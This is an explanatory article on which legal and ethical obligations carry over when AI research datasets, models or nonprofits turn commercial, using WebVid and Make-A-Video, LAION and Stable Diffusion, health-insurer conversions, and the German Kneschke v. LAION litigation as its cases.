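# When AI research becomes a commercial product: which obligations carry over

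## What changes when research becomes a product

Companies build many commercial artificial intelligence (AI) products from datasets and models that were first made or released for research. For example, a university may have copied videos under a legal rule that favours research, or a laboratory may have released a model for academic use only. Some AI companies began as charities, or published safety promises while they still described themselves as research labs. A status shift is the move of a dataset, model, organisation or promise from research or charitable use to commercial use. Lawyers, researchers and companies disagree about which of the original conditions still apply after the move. The disagreement involves copyright, privacy and charity law as well as AI regulation. It also has financial stakes, because the people who supplied the material or the donations often have no share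 in the later sale.

### From stock footage to a video generator

Shutterstock is an American company that licenses photographs and video clips to publishers, advertisers and film-makers. It puts free, watermarked previews of its clips online so that buyers can see them before they pay. The April 2024 version of Shutterstock's *Terms of Service* lets customers use a watermarked clip in a test or rough cut, but not show it to the public, remove the watermark or pass the clip on. The terms may have been different in 2021, when this chain begins.

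*Frozen in Time* (Bain, Nagrani and colleagues, 2021) describes a system, built at the University of Oxford, that finds a video from a written description. Such a system learns from a dataset, a collection of examples that a computer can process, and this one needed captioned video. The largest dataset available, HowTo100M, paired 136 million clips with automatic transcripts of speech, which often had little to do with the picture. The Oxford group instead scraped (copied automatically and in bulk) 2.5 million clips with captions that people had written, and later extended the collection to more than 10 million under the name WebVid-10M. During training, a program adjusts its internal numbers, example by example, until its outputs fit the data better. Good captions made up for the much smaller collection. After training on the 2.5 million clips, the system ranked the right video first for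 26.0% of queries on a standard test, against 24.1% after training on 17 million pairs from HowTo100M.

Bain and colleagues justified the use legally in one sentence, citing the UK Intellectual Property Office's copyright exceptions for non-commercial research and private study. They named the source only as the web. The Royal Society, a British research council and a Google PhD fellowship funded their work.

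The WebVid group did not distribute the video clips. According to the *WebVid Dataset* page on GitHub, a copy of the project's early instructions, the group did not own the videos and so could not legally provide them. The page offered a file of captions and web links, with a short program that downloaded each clip from its source, so every user made a new set of copies. Users also had to accept terms of access. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, a commenter on the *Frozen in Time* page summarised these terms as a 12-month licence for non-commercial research.

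On 29 September 2022 Meta announced Make-A-Video, a system that turns a written prompt into a short clip. Singer, Polyak and colleagues (2022), in *Make-A-Video*, first trained an image generator on 2.3 billion captioned pictures from LAION, a nonprofit collection also used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. They then added layers to connect one frame with the next and fine-tuned the model, adjusting its weights (the numbers it had learned) by training it further on video. WebVid-10M was the only video dataset used for two components, one that generates the first 16 frames and one that fills the gaps between them to make 76. A third component, which sharpens the picture, also learned from 10 million clips in a Microsoft dataset drawn from YouTube.

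The Meta team used only the video clips from WebVid and didn't need the captions that had made the dataset valuable at Oxford. The clips had watermarks, even though the team had filtered its image data to remove pictures that probably had them.

The source became known on the day of the announcement. In *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) describes loading the file of links into a searchable database and finding 10,727,582 videos, all at Shutterstock addresses. As far as he could tell, they were the free watermarked previews.

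Singer and colleagues called their datasets "public" and "open-source", and Meta AI's *Introducing Make-A-Video* (2022) presented the use of publicly available data as a gain in transparency. It was more transparent in that outsiders could check the data. But public access to a file doesn't settle who may copy it or for what purpose. Singer and colleagues cite no licence for the clips and do not describe how Meta obtained them. The Oxford file held only links, so Meta most likely downloaded the previews from Shutterstock's servers itself.

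The Oxford group got leading results and a widely used dataset; the commenter at Hugging Face counted at least 49 papers that used it. Meta got a video generator without having to collect its own footage, and human raters preferred its videos about three times in four to those of CogVideo, then the only comparable public model. Meta did not yet have a product. Popular Science's *Meta is pivoting to video with its new AI generator* reported that only researchers at Meta could use the system at launch, although others could register their interest. So in September 2022 corporate research was building on university research, and commercial use could reasonably be expected. Neither research team reports any payment to Shutterstock or to the people who filmed the clips.

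Shutterstock was later paid for other uses of its material. On 12 January 2023 Shutterstock (2023) announced that Meta would use its images, videos and music to develop, train and evaluate machine-learning systems, and described this as the expansion of a long-standing relationship. The next year Shutterstock sent the university a cease and desist request. Max Bain, writing as m-bain on the 2021 project page, *WebVid Dataset*, told users that after the request the links and captions were no longer available as of 23 February 2024. He added that researchers could still report results on WebVid for non-commercial purposes. By then copies had spread, and an account called TempoFunk had posted one, *webvid-10M*, on Hugging Face with a software licence attached. Shutterstock now licenses the kind of material the Oxford group took for free, and in March 2026 it announced a major expansion of its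 licensed training datasets (Shutterstock, 2026).

### The charge of data laundering

The day after Meta's announcement, Andy Baio, a writer and programmer who had earlier built a search tool for LAION's images with Willison, published the essay *AI Data Laundering* on the blog Waxy. Baio treated the route from Shutterstock through Oxford to Meta as normal practice in the industry, in which universities and nonprofits collect the data and sometimes train the models, and companies then use the results commercially. Other examples in the essay included Stable Diffusion and MegaFace, a face-recognition dataset that University of Washington researchers had assembled from photographs on Flickr.

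Baio argued that this division of labour lets companies avoid accountability and perhaps legal liability. He conceded that nobody yet knew whether training on copyrighted material infringes copyright, but said that infringement is harder to claim when the data collection and training happened in a non-commercial setting.

The name "data laundering" has stuck, but it implies more than the argument claims. Money laundering starts with the proceeds of a crime, and the launderer knows or suspects where they came from and usually tries to hide it. Applying the word to data therefore suggests that the first copying was illegal, and that the parties planned the detour or disguised the source. The evidence for this is thin in the WebVid case. The Oxford group claimed a legal exception, and Shutterstock's cease and desist request is only a claimant's demand. Bain and colleagues released their first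 dataset about 17 months before Make-A-Video, for a different task, and acknowledge no money from Meta. Google's fellowship did put company money into academic work, which is part of what worries critics, but Google competes with Meta.

The evidence is mixed on whether the source of the clips was disguised. The Oxford paper never mentions Shutterstock, which is an omission because every clip came from there. But the links to the clips revealed the source, the project page mentioned stock footage sites, and Meta named its datasets. Willison traced the clips in less than a day.

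Without its insinuations, the laundering charge is a claim about effects that doesn't depend on a plot. Even if everyone acts in good faith, a company can end up training on footage it has no licence for, while the only people who stated a legal ground for copying it work at a university and had a different purpose. If the conditions on the research copies also bind the company, getting the footage through Oxford gives it no legal protection. But the company may have had nothing to launder if those conditions don't apply to it. Calling the process "laundering" skips over the disputed question of whether they do.

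### Four kinds of permission

Part of the confusion comes from calling every permission a licence. The Oxford group relied on an exception in law, Shutterstock sells licences, OpenAI began as a charity with a charitable purpose, and Meta's announcement contained voluntary promises. The four differ in their source and in who can complain when someone oversteps them.

| Permission | Who grants it | What the user gives in return | Who can enforce the limits | What usually ends it |
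|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception in law | The legislature, without asking the rights holder | Often no money, but the user must meet the conditions | The rights holder, by suing for infringement | A use outside the conditions, or a change in the law |
| Licence or contract | The rights holder, or whoever controls access | Payment, credit, or limits on use | The rights holder or the other party | Expiry, breach or termination |
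| Charitable purpose | The founders write it and the state recognises it, often with tax relief | The charity commits its assets to the purpose | Chiefly an attorney general or a charity regulator | A change that the authorities accept, or dissolution |
| Voluntary promise | The body that makes it | Nothing formal; the maker hopes for trust | Often nobody, unless another law or a contract gives the promise force | A revision by the maker |

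Bain and colleagues cited general guidance rather than a particular copyright exception, but section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* fits their work best. It allows a person with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis without the owner's permission, provided that the sole purpose is non-commercial research and that the copy carries an acknowledgement where practicable. A contract term that forbids such copying is unenforceable, so Shutterstock's terms could not have blocked copying that met these conditions. But anyone who transfers the copy to another person, or uses it for another purpose, infringes copyright unless the owner agrees.

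A licence can be as wide or as narrow as the parties like. Shutterstock, for example, says that buyers of its training datasets may use the content only to train machine-learning and computer-vision models. However, nobody can license rights they do not hold. The Oxford group attached terms to its own file of links, but it could not give Meta or anyone else the copyright owner's permission to copy the clips, and it stated plainly in its instructions that it did not own them.

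Charitable purpose is, in a looser sense, a permission to collect donations, and often to pay less tax, on the understanding that what the organisation owns will serve the purpose in its founding documents. The organisation may sell things and even own a company, but the proceeds have to go back to the purpose. Because the beneficiaries are the public at large, the law generally leaves enforcement to a public official. Donors who feel cheated often cannot sue unless they attached written conditions to their gift. When a charity closes, its remaining assets normally go to another charity, not to its founders or managers.

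A promise is the easiest of the four to make. Meta AI's announcement included a "continued commitment to open science" and a plan to release a demonstration of Make-A-Video. Readers paid nothing for that plan and gained no right to the demonstration. Promises can still have legal consequences. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's false public statements or broken public promises as consumer deception. Investors can sometimes sue over statements that misled them, and a customer can ask for a promise to be written into a contract, which makes it a different kind of permission. Otherwise, the penalty for breaking a promise is a loss of reputation.

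One product can depend on several of these. A charity might train a model on clips copied under a copyright exception, release the weights under a licence and promise never to sell access. A copyright owner, a licensee, an attorney general and a supporter may all object if the charity then becomes a company, and each would need a different argument.

### Three kinds of shift

It also matters what, if anything, has moved to a new organisation. Sometimes the same organisation keeps the staff, servers and weights but starts seeking revenue, as Meta would have done if it had turned Make-A-Video from an internal research system into a paid service. There is then no new recipient, so the dispute is over whether permission for the old purpose covers the new one, and whether the organisation was free to change its purpose in the first place.

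In other cases the artifact passes to another organization, as the WebVid file passed from Oxford to Meta. The recipient may never have dealt with the original owner and may know little about the terms the first organization worked under. The dispute is then over whether those terms still apply after the transfer, and whether the recipient needs its own permission for any copies it makes.

Research can also produce something new from the material it copies. Make-A-Video learned about motion largely from Shutterstock clips, but its weights are not a collection of those clips. Section 29A restricts what people may do with the copy and has no rule about what they learn from it. The British law firm Mills & Reeve, in a note on the exception, thought that researchers might be able to use the results of such research commercially, but warned that under official guidance they should be scrupulous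 about their purpose. The drafters of most research permissions did not have to consider whether a trained model counts as a result, a copy or something in between.

The WebVid chain contains a transfer with a new creation on top of it, and people arguing about it often go wrong by using a fact about one to answer a question about the other. The Oxford group's real research purpose is relevant to the copies made at Oxford, but tells us little about those Meta made. If the weights contain no video files, that is relevant to what Meta may do with the model, but it doesn't explain on what terms Meta copied ten million previews to train it.

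## Three answers to what carries over

*Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, published by the U.S. Copyright Office in August 2023, asked the public how fair use should apply when someone builds a dataset or model for research and a company later adapts it for commercial use, as in the chain from Oxford to Meta. Fair use is a defence that decides many American copyright disputes, and courts weigh four factors in applying it, including whether the use is commercial. The office also asked whether it matters if the company paid for the research. Its example was Stable Diffusion, which researchers at a Munich university reportedly helped to develop and which the company Stability AI uses.

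Trade groups, investors, AI companies and nonprofits sent in comments, and lawyers have continued to argue since. Their answers fall roughly into three groups, named here for convenience. On the continuity view, the conditions on a dataset, model, organisation or promise still apply in commercial use. On the separate-acts view, each act of copying, training or selling has its own actor, purpose and law, so a condition on one doesn't determine what applies to the next. On the new-terms view, moving to commercial use is legitimate but should trigger new, enforceable obligations. A person can hold one view about copyright and another about charities.

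### The continuity view

The argument starts from the idea that permission for one purpose doesn't automatically cover another. Someone who lends a car for a hospital visit hasn't agreed to its use as a taxi. Similarly, a legislature lets researchers copy without payment because it expects new knowledge and little harm to the owner's sales. If the user drops the research, the reason for allowing the copying no longer applies. Section 29A of the UK copyright act has this structure.

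*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) applies the idea to AI at length, using the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) as its main example. Ai2 is a nonprofit that releases its models and datasets openly, and David Atkinson, a lawyer and academic, was its in-house counsel until January 2025. Privacy laws in Europe and California relax some duties for scientific research or exempt nonprofits. Atkinson argues that lawmakers did this on the understanding that the data would be used only for those purposes. When a nonprofit gathers data under such rules and then gives it to anyone who asks, Atkinson writes, "the exemption becomes a loophole". Companies only have to wait for the nonprofit to "perform actions they could not legally perform themselves" and then download the results.

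Lawmakers may not have shared that understanding. The passage on research that Atkinson quotes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation includes technological development and "privately funded research", so its drafters seem to have expected companies to benefit too. The argument is stronger for exceptions that name a non-commercial purpose, such as section 29A.

The continuity view also relies on the rule that nobody can pass on more rights than they hold. Atkinson's example is DataComp-LM, a collection of 240 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. Researchers from universities, nonprofits and companies extracted the text and released it under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that lets anyone reuse material commercially if they give credit, although the people who wrote the pages had not agreed to this. Other groups use ODC-BY, a licence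 that covers only the database and includes a warning that the contents may have other owners. Atkinson thinks this also misleads people, because hardly anyone who downloads such a dataset checks the legal status of everything in it.

Finally, if conditions lapse at each handover, anyone can remove them by adding a handover. The Copyright Alliance (2023), which represents American copyright owners, told the Copyright Office that AI companies fund universities and nonprofits to build datasets "under the guise of supporting noncommercial research activities" and then use the datasets in products. It also complained about Meta's language model LLaMA. Meta released the first version for research and licensed the second for most commercial uses.

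A company can get data through another organization without anyone having funded or planned the arrangement. Atkinson points out that many websites block the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) of OpenAI and other developers but not Common Crawl's. A company can truthfully say that it respects those blocks and still get the pages from Common Crawl.

Atkinson doesn't want to end research copying, and proposes a safe harbour, a rule that shields people from liability as long as they meet set conditions. There are four:

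- The institution must be a nonprofit.
- Its primary purpose must be scientific research, not product development.
- Everything it releases must be for non-commercial use and under share-alike terms, which oblige people who build on the material to pass it on under the same licence.
- Only verified researchers may have access.

An institution that doesn't meet the requirements could still ask a democratic body for an exemption. Nobody would need one for datasets containing only licensed or public domain material.

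Ai2 would not meet these strict conditions because it releases models and data under licences that allow commercial use. Common Crawl would also fail because anyone can download its archive. The Oxford group comes closer because its terms of access are non-commercial, but asking users to accept terms doesn't verify who they are. Atkinson accepts that the approach could make open AI development prohibitively expensive, but argues that supporters of open development haven't shown benefits large enough to justify an exemption.

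The main objection to the continuity view is that it turns a limit on copying into a limit on knowledge. Researchers copy works to learn from them, and if the conditions on those copies apply to every later product, a company would owe something for almost every study it draws on. Atkinson concedes that the view also has a legal weakness. A copyright licence on a model works only if someone owns copyright in the model, and it is unclear whether anyone does. If nobody does, such licences "cannot bind downstream uses".

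For datasets, supporters of the continuity view can reply that the licence doesn't have to bind later users, because copyright in the original works binds everyone, including people who never agreed to anything. The Copyright Alliance notes that even a dataset made up only of links leads to copying. This reply works well against Meta, which needed its own copies of the previews. It works much less well against a company that downloads finished weights from a university and never handles the training data. To cover that company, the continuity view must also claim that the weights themselves contain something the original owners control.

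### The separate-acts view

Supporters of the separate-acts view argue instead that legislatures created research exceptions so that results would spread, including to companies. Ai2 made a similar argument for open research to the Copyright Office in November 2023, in a passage that Atkinson quotes in order to attack. The institute credited the ability to build on earlier work with "technical and economic advances", and gave the example of BERT, a language model whose open release in 2018 led to much further work. On this view, a rule that kept such results inside laboratories would defeat much of the purpose of allowing the research.

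The German nonprofit LAION, whose image dataset Meta used for Make-A-Video, describes its own role narrowly. In *Questions, answered*, it calls its datasets "simply indexes to the internet". It says it downloaded pictures to compare them with their captions and then discarded them, and it claims the German and EU research exceptions for this work. Anyone who wants the pictures has to download them again from the links in the datasets. LAION claims the same freedom for any organisation that publishes such links for research, but makes no claim for companies that fetch the pictures to build products.

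LAION says its dataset is for research, not commercial use, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Yet it released the revised version, Re-LAION-5B, under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use. These positions are consistent if each user's purpose is considered separately, so that LAION's purpose is research even if others use the dataset for something else. A Hamburg court applied similar reasoning. It judged LAION by its own acts and gave no weight to companies' use of the dataset, according to The Decoder's *German court allows non-profit LAION to scrape copyrighted images for AI training*.

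A contract also normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Common Crawl's terms prohibit violating intellectual property rights, among other things. But *AI Models' Link To Nonprofit Data Raises Fair Use Question* (Moreno, 2024) reports that Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, acknowledged that people can download the data without clicking to agree. A company that gets the data from someone else's copy has even less of a connection to those terms.

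Developers mainly argue that a model takes facts and patterns from a work, not its expression. Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to use. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in *Comments of a16z* (2023), told the Copyright Office that training algorithms "extract facts and statistical patterns" and that models are "not vast warehouses of copyrighted material". Meta made a similar argument in its own letter, as The Decoder's *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data* reports. OpenAI compared its models to "a person who has read a book and sets it down", in a comment that Moreno quotes. If this is right, copyright conditions cannot carry over to the model, because it contains nothing that copyright protects.

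The comparison with a reader has a weak point, because readers may learn freely from a book but still have to obtain it lawfully. Atkinson, in *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?*, argues that if learning excuses a company that downloads almost any work it likes, it should excuse everyone else who does the same. The argument about facts and patterns therefore defends the finished model better than the copying that came before it.

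Organisations can also change lawfully. Companies amend their charters, universities set up businesses, and charities may sell their assets at a fair price. If a lab did honest research in 2016, selling a product in 2023 does not make that research dishonest. On the separate-acts view, company law should govern what the lab does as a company, and charity law should govern what it did as a charity.

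But people can divide up a job so that none of them does anything unlawful, and end up with something none of them could lawfully have made alone. This looks worse when the company at the end of the chain pays the researchers at the start. The Copyright Alliance says that Stability AI funded both LAION's work on its largest dataset and the Munich researchers behind Stable Diffusion.

Supporters can answer that judging each act separately includes judging the company's own use. Evan Gourvitz, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told Moreno that payments between the organisations matter less than how the company uses the material, particularly whether the use is commercial and undercuts a market for licences. The university's good purpose then doesn't count in the company's favour. But Moreno reports that some AI companies have defended their use of nonprofit datasets as fair use because the nonprofits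 collect the content for academic research and give it away. This argument is inconsistent with the separate-acts view, because it extends the research permission to the company without the conditions that came with it. It probably comes closest to what critics mean by laundering.

Applied consistently, the separate-acts view therefore requires Meta to have its own licence or legal defence for downloading the clips, just as the continuity view does. The two views differ more over a company that receives only the weights, and over whether Oxford did anything wrong by making the chain possible.

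### The new-terms view

People who hold the new-terms view accept that research leads to products and that charities sometimes become companies. They think the shift is the time to settle what the new business owes, and to whom. The best-developed model comes from American health care.

In the 1990s many US nonprofit hospitals and health insurers, including several regional Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, became for-profit companies or sold themselves to one. Such an organisation can't simply give its value to shareholders, because it built that value with tax relief and a commitment to serve the public. The usual solution was to put the full value into a charitable foundation, often a new one devoted to health, which kept the money tied to a public purpose. Once a state regulator or attorney general had reviewed the plan, the business could operate for profit.

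Blue Cross of California shows how much depends on the review. In 1993 the nonprofit insurer moved most of its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold some of WellPoint's shares to the public. The sale brought Blue Cross $517 million, according to the company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*. Blue Cross itself was still a nonprofit, so formally it had not converted. State regulators approved the deal without requiring a payment to charity.

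In 1994 California's Department of Corporations decided that the deal had failed to protect the charitable assets, according to Consumer Reports (2013). Blue Cross then proposed to give $100 million to charity. Gary Mendoza, the state's corporations commissioner, refused because the sum was far too small for the value the company had built up as a charity, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*. By February 1996 regulators had required Blue Cross to dedicate its 80% stake in WellPoint to charitable purposes. The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996) reported a plan for two charities with about $3 billion between them.

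The advocacy group Community Catalyst, in *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004), puts the final sum at over $3.2 billion, more than thirty times the first offer. The money, in cash and shares in the new company, went to the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The regulator hired independent consultants to help value the company and design the foundations. According to the Los Angeles Business Journal, the Endowment started with $900 million and had to spend at least another $150 million over three years to meet the attorney general's requirements. The Foundation started with $2.1 billion. The Endowment still has more than $3 billion in assets.

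Other states got very different results. Community Catalyst records that in Colorado, where several companies competed for the local Blue Cross plan, the insurer Anthem first promised a foundation at least $100 million and ended up paying $155 million. Connecticut's insurance department approved Anthem's merger with the plan there in 1997, but state officials and advocacy groups had to sue to get about $41 million for a foundation two years later. Gray (2003), in *In This Issue*, reports conversions in more than a dozen states, but regulators in Maryland and Kansas rejected them. The USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy's *Health Philanthropy* put the combined assets of all such health foundations nationwide at $13 billion.

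The Californian public would have received nothing under the 1993 approval and about 3% of the eventual sum under the first offer. So a review protects the public only if the reviewer can refuse approval and someone independent of the company determines its value.

The closest parallel in AI is a charity that becomes a company, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware set terms for OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. New terms for datasets would probably let a company build on research copies but require it to pay copyright owners once it sold a product. Justin Hughes, a professor at Loyola Law School, told Moreno that the copyright dispute is "just a fight about the cost of the inputs" and not about whether generative AI will exist. Other lawyers compared the dispute to music, where Apple's iTunes began charging $1 a download after widespread free copying.

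The main objection is that nobody could run such a system for AI. The regulator in California dealt with one organisation, whose main asset was a stake in a listed company and so had a market price. A language model may learn from billions of works, many by people nobody can identify. Andreessen Horowitz calls licensing them "all but impossible". It notes that the American scheme for paying music royalties has had trouble getting money to the right people, even with only about 25 million works. The firm also estimates that paying owners more than a negligible amount would cost developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It invests in AI start-ups and so has an interest in free training data, but the problem of finding the owners is real. The Copyright Alliance worries about compulsory payment for a different reason. It wants owners to keep the right to refuse.

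Deals for large collections are possible. By October 2023 the Copyright Alliance had listed several, including a six-year agreement between Shutterstock and OpenAI. Shutterstock had announced its deal with Meta that January. Payment looks much less practical for blog posts and forum comments, so new terms for those would probably have to be duties, such as disclosing sources or leaving out works on request.

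### Where the views part

Whether a research purpose covers later commercial use depends largely on when the purpose is assessed. If only the purpose at the time of copying counts, a university's copies stay lawful whatever happens later. If the purpose has to last as long as the copy does, a lawful copy can become unlawful when someone moves it to a product team. A lab that planned a product from the start has a weak claim to a research purpose under either rule. Meaghan Kent, a lawyer at Morgan Lewis, wondered whether commercial use removes fair use for the institution that made the dataset or for the end user, and told Moreno that "courts could go different ways on this".

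**Do terms survive copying and training?** The answer depends partly on how much of a work remains in the weights. Andreessen Horowitz cites research that found memorisation rates of roughly 1% in models trained on data without duplicates. Atkinson cites later work that found Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books, including *1984*, almost entirely. Both findings can be true, because the average can be low even if a model has memorised a few works almost completely. Terms that rest on a contract also raise the separate question of who agreed to them.

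**Is people's consent tied to purpose?** Copyright owners often want to be paid, but a patient who lets a hospital use a scan for research may not care about money and may simply not want a company to have it. The continuity view is most persuasive here, and US regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy models built from wrongly obtained data. The new-terms view suggests asking the patient again. Either way, as Atkinson describes, a publisher that has released a dataset can't recall the copies others have downloaded.

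**Do a charity's duties bind its successor?** In California, the charitable duties stayed with the money, and WellPoint continued as a commercial insurer. This arrangement works reasonably well if a charity exists to pay for health care, because a foundation can spend the money on the same purpose. It works less well if the charity exists to keep control of something, such as a powerful technology, because even a very large endowment may not be enough to buy back that control.

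**Does a promise bind?** On the separate-acts view, a lab may revise a published commitment unless a contract or law prevents it. Someone who holds the continuity view has to explain who is entitled to insist on the original wording. On the new-terms view, the lab should put its promise into an enforceable form before it sells anything, but that only works if somebody has the power to make the lab do so.

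## Research datasets under European and British copyright law

European countries have no general defence like American fair use, so anyone who copies a protected work there needs either the owner's permission or a statutory exception. The EU's 2019 copyright directive (2019/790) contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text, images or other data. Article 3 covers research organisations, and Article 4 covers everyone, including companies. Germany wrote them into its Copyright Act as sections 60d and 44b respectively. Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the directive, so it still relies on an older exception, section 29A, which is the one that best fits the Oxford group's work on WebVid.

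### Two exceptions in the EU and one in Britain

| | Article 3 (section 60d in Germany) | Article 4 (section 44b in Germany) | Section 29A (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives | Anyone | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any, including profit | Non-commercial research only |
| Access to the work | Must be lawful | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
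| Can owners opt out? | No | Yes, but for online works only in machine-readable form | No |
| Role of companies | No exception if a company has decisive influence over the organisation and preferential access to its results | No limit | No separate rule, but a commercial purpose rules the exception out |
| Keeping the copies | Securely, for research and for checking results | Only as long as the mining requires | No time limit, but no transfer or other use without the owner's consent |

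Whether copying is allowed depends on its purpose under section 29A and mainly on who does it under Article 3. To qualify under Article 3, a research organisation must be a nonprofit, reinvest all its profits in research or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It may work with companies, and the directive's preamble allows for such partnerships. A British researcher whose project also has a commercial aim falls outside section 29A, even at a university.

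The rule on decisive influence keeps a company from using a research organisation it controls as a front. It applies only if the company has real control, for instance as a shareholder or member, and also gets access to the results on better terms than others. An organisation can easily avoid the second condition by publishing everything for everyone at the same time, because nobody then has preferential access, however much one company gains from the publication.

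Article 4 reduces what a company can gain from laundering. A German company may copy pictures that are freely accessible and mine them for profit, so it needs a nonprofit's help only if the copyright owner has opted out. British companies have no such exception. The British government proposed one, with an opt-out, in December 2024, but musicians and publishers strongly opposed it.

### From LAION's links to Stable Diffusion

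LAION, the Hamburg nonprofit that also supplied the picture data for Make-A-Video, built its largest dataset in 2021 and 2022. Germany's Federal Court of Justice described the process in a press release, translated in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). LAION started from an American collection of web addresses and picture descriptions. It checked each picture against its description, dropped the pairs that didn't match well enough, and published the remaining 5.85 billion for free as links and text.

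Meanwhile, Björn Ommer's research group at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich had developed latent diffusion, a way to generate images with less computing power. The program compresses each training picture into a much smaller set of numbers, adds random noise to them, and learns to remove the noise using the picture's caption. After training, it can generate a new picture from pure noise and a new caption.

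Stability AI, a London company, supplied computing power for a large version of this model, which the developers trained on parts of LAION's dataset. The model's documentation lists 150,000 hours of GPU time in Amazon's eastern US region. In August 2022 Stability AI released the weights as Stable Diffusion, under a licence that allows commercial use, and it sold access to the model through its DreamStudio website. Two months later it announced $101 million in new investment.

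The company helped pay for the university research that it then sold. According to the Copyright Alliance, it also helped pay for LAION's work. Whether it needed permission from the people who made the pictures depends on what happened to each picture at each step. The facts about the first step come from one photographer's lawsuit.

### The download: *Kneschke v. LAION*

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, had licensed a picture to a stock photo agency, which showed a preview online. LAION downloaded the preview in the second half of 2021. The agency's terms had forbidden visitors to use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on its site since at least January of that year, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. Kneschke sought an injunction against LAION over the copy. He didn't sue Stability AI, and the case didn't depend on whether his picture had been used to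 train a model.

According to Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* (2026), LAION argued that the copy was only temporary, that it served text and data mining, and that Kneschke had implicitly consented. On 27 September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court accepted the second argument and dismissed the claim under section 60d. It thought that making a dataset could count as research even if LAION pursued no research question of its own, because scientists could use the dataset for free. The court did not decide whether section 44b applied, but it remarked that an opt-out in ordinary language would generally be enough.

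On 10 December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal (case 5 U 104/24), relying on both exceptions. Under section 60d, it classed building the dataset as applied research because the process was methodical, verifiable and aimed at future knowledge. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* adds that the judges gave weight to LAION's new filtering methods, such as its use of CLIP, a program that scores how well an image matches a text. The judges did not see the work as mere technical preparation for somebody else.

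In the court's view, later commercial use did not defeat the exception, because openly published results are available to companies as well as everyone else. The court judged LAION a non-commercial body, regardless of what others earned from its data, because its statutes commit it to non-commercial aims and it charges nothing.

Kneschke also argued that companies backed LAION. He cited computing power LAION had received, a $5,000 payment for access to data, and members who worked for Google and Stability AI. According to Bird & Bird, the court found that none of this amounted to control over the research. Employees of a technology company may belong to a nonprofit as long as they don't run it on their employer's behalf. Freshfields notes that there was also no evidence that the companies had privileged access to the results.

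This is almost purely the separate-acts view, and it makes laundering hard to prove. Kneschke had to prove decisive influence, although outsiders rarely see the agreements between a company and the nonprofit it supports. The outcome could change if a claimant produced a contract that let a sponsor choose the data or receive it early.

The research label may not have mattered for this photograph. The appeal judges held that section 44b also covered the download, which Freshfields reads as an attempt to protect the judgment against a further appeal. Comparing a picture with its caption is an automated analysis that yields information, namely whether the two match. The agency had banned bots, and the judges accepted that a photographer can rely on his agency's opt-out, but they found this one invalid because it was not machine-readable when LAION made the copy. A machine had to be able to interpret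 the ban as well as detect it, and Kneschke had not shown that software could do so in 2021. He argued too late that such a program would have been easy to write. On this reasoning, a company could have made the same copy for profit in 2021.

The ruling on opt-outs may not help developers for long. The court tied the standard to the technology available at the time of copying, and current language models can read terms of service. An opt-out written in plain language that failed in 2021 might therefore work for a download made today, which would give more companies a reason to want a research organisation to do the copying.

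Finally, the judges applied the three-step test, which limits every exception in EU and international copyright law. An exception may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. Kneschke argued that image generators would compete with him. The court answered that the dataset didn't compete with his licensing business and that possible future harm from AI models could not make the preparatory copy unlawful. The court also weighed in LAION's favour that owners could opt out. That argument is weak under section 60d, which gives owners no opt-out. If courts always leave the harm from competing models to a later step, a court must be able to judge that harm when the later step occurs.

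The Hamburg judges did not decide whether training is lawful. According to the Federal Court's summary, they considered it irrelevant whether later training meets the requirements of text and data mining, because the comparison of picture and caption already met them. Their remarks on training did not affect the result, but they show that the judges leaned towards allowing it. Bird & Bird report that the judges extended the mining exception to generative AI and cited the EU's AI Act in support. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* also says they rejected a reading that would exclude AI training.

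Kneschke took the case to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026 (I ZR 281/25). According to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy in the legal sense and stressed that the case concerned only the dataset. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining. Koch said the court would have to refer any open question of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

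### Publishing the links

Publishing the dataset falls under a different right, the owner's right to make a work available to the public. Kneschke's claim did not concern that right. LAION's dataset consists of links to works that their owners have put freely online. Since its *Svensson* ruling in 2014, the EU Court of Justice has generally treated such links as lawful because they reach no new public.

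Publishing the pictures would have been much riskier. Section 60d lets non-commercial researchers share their mining copies only with a defined group for joint research and with individuals who check the quality of the work. The exception covers LAION's private copies but would not cover an open archive of 5.85 billion photographs.

### Commercial training

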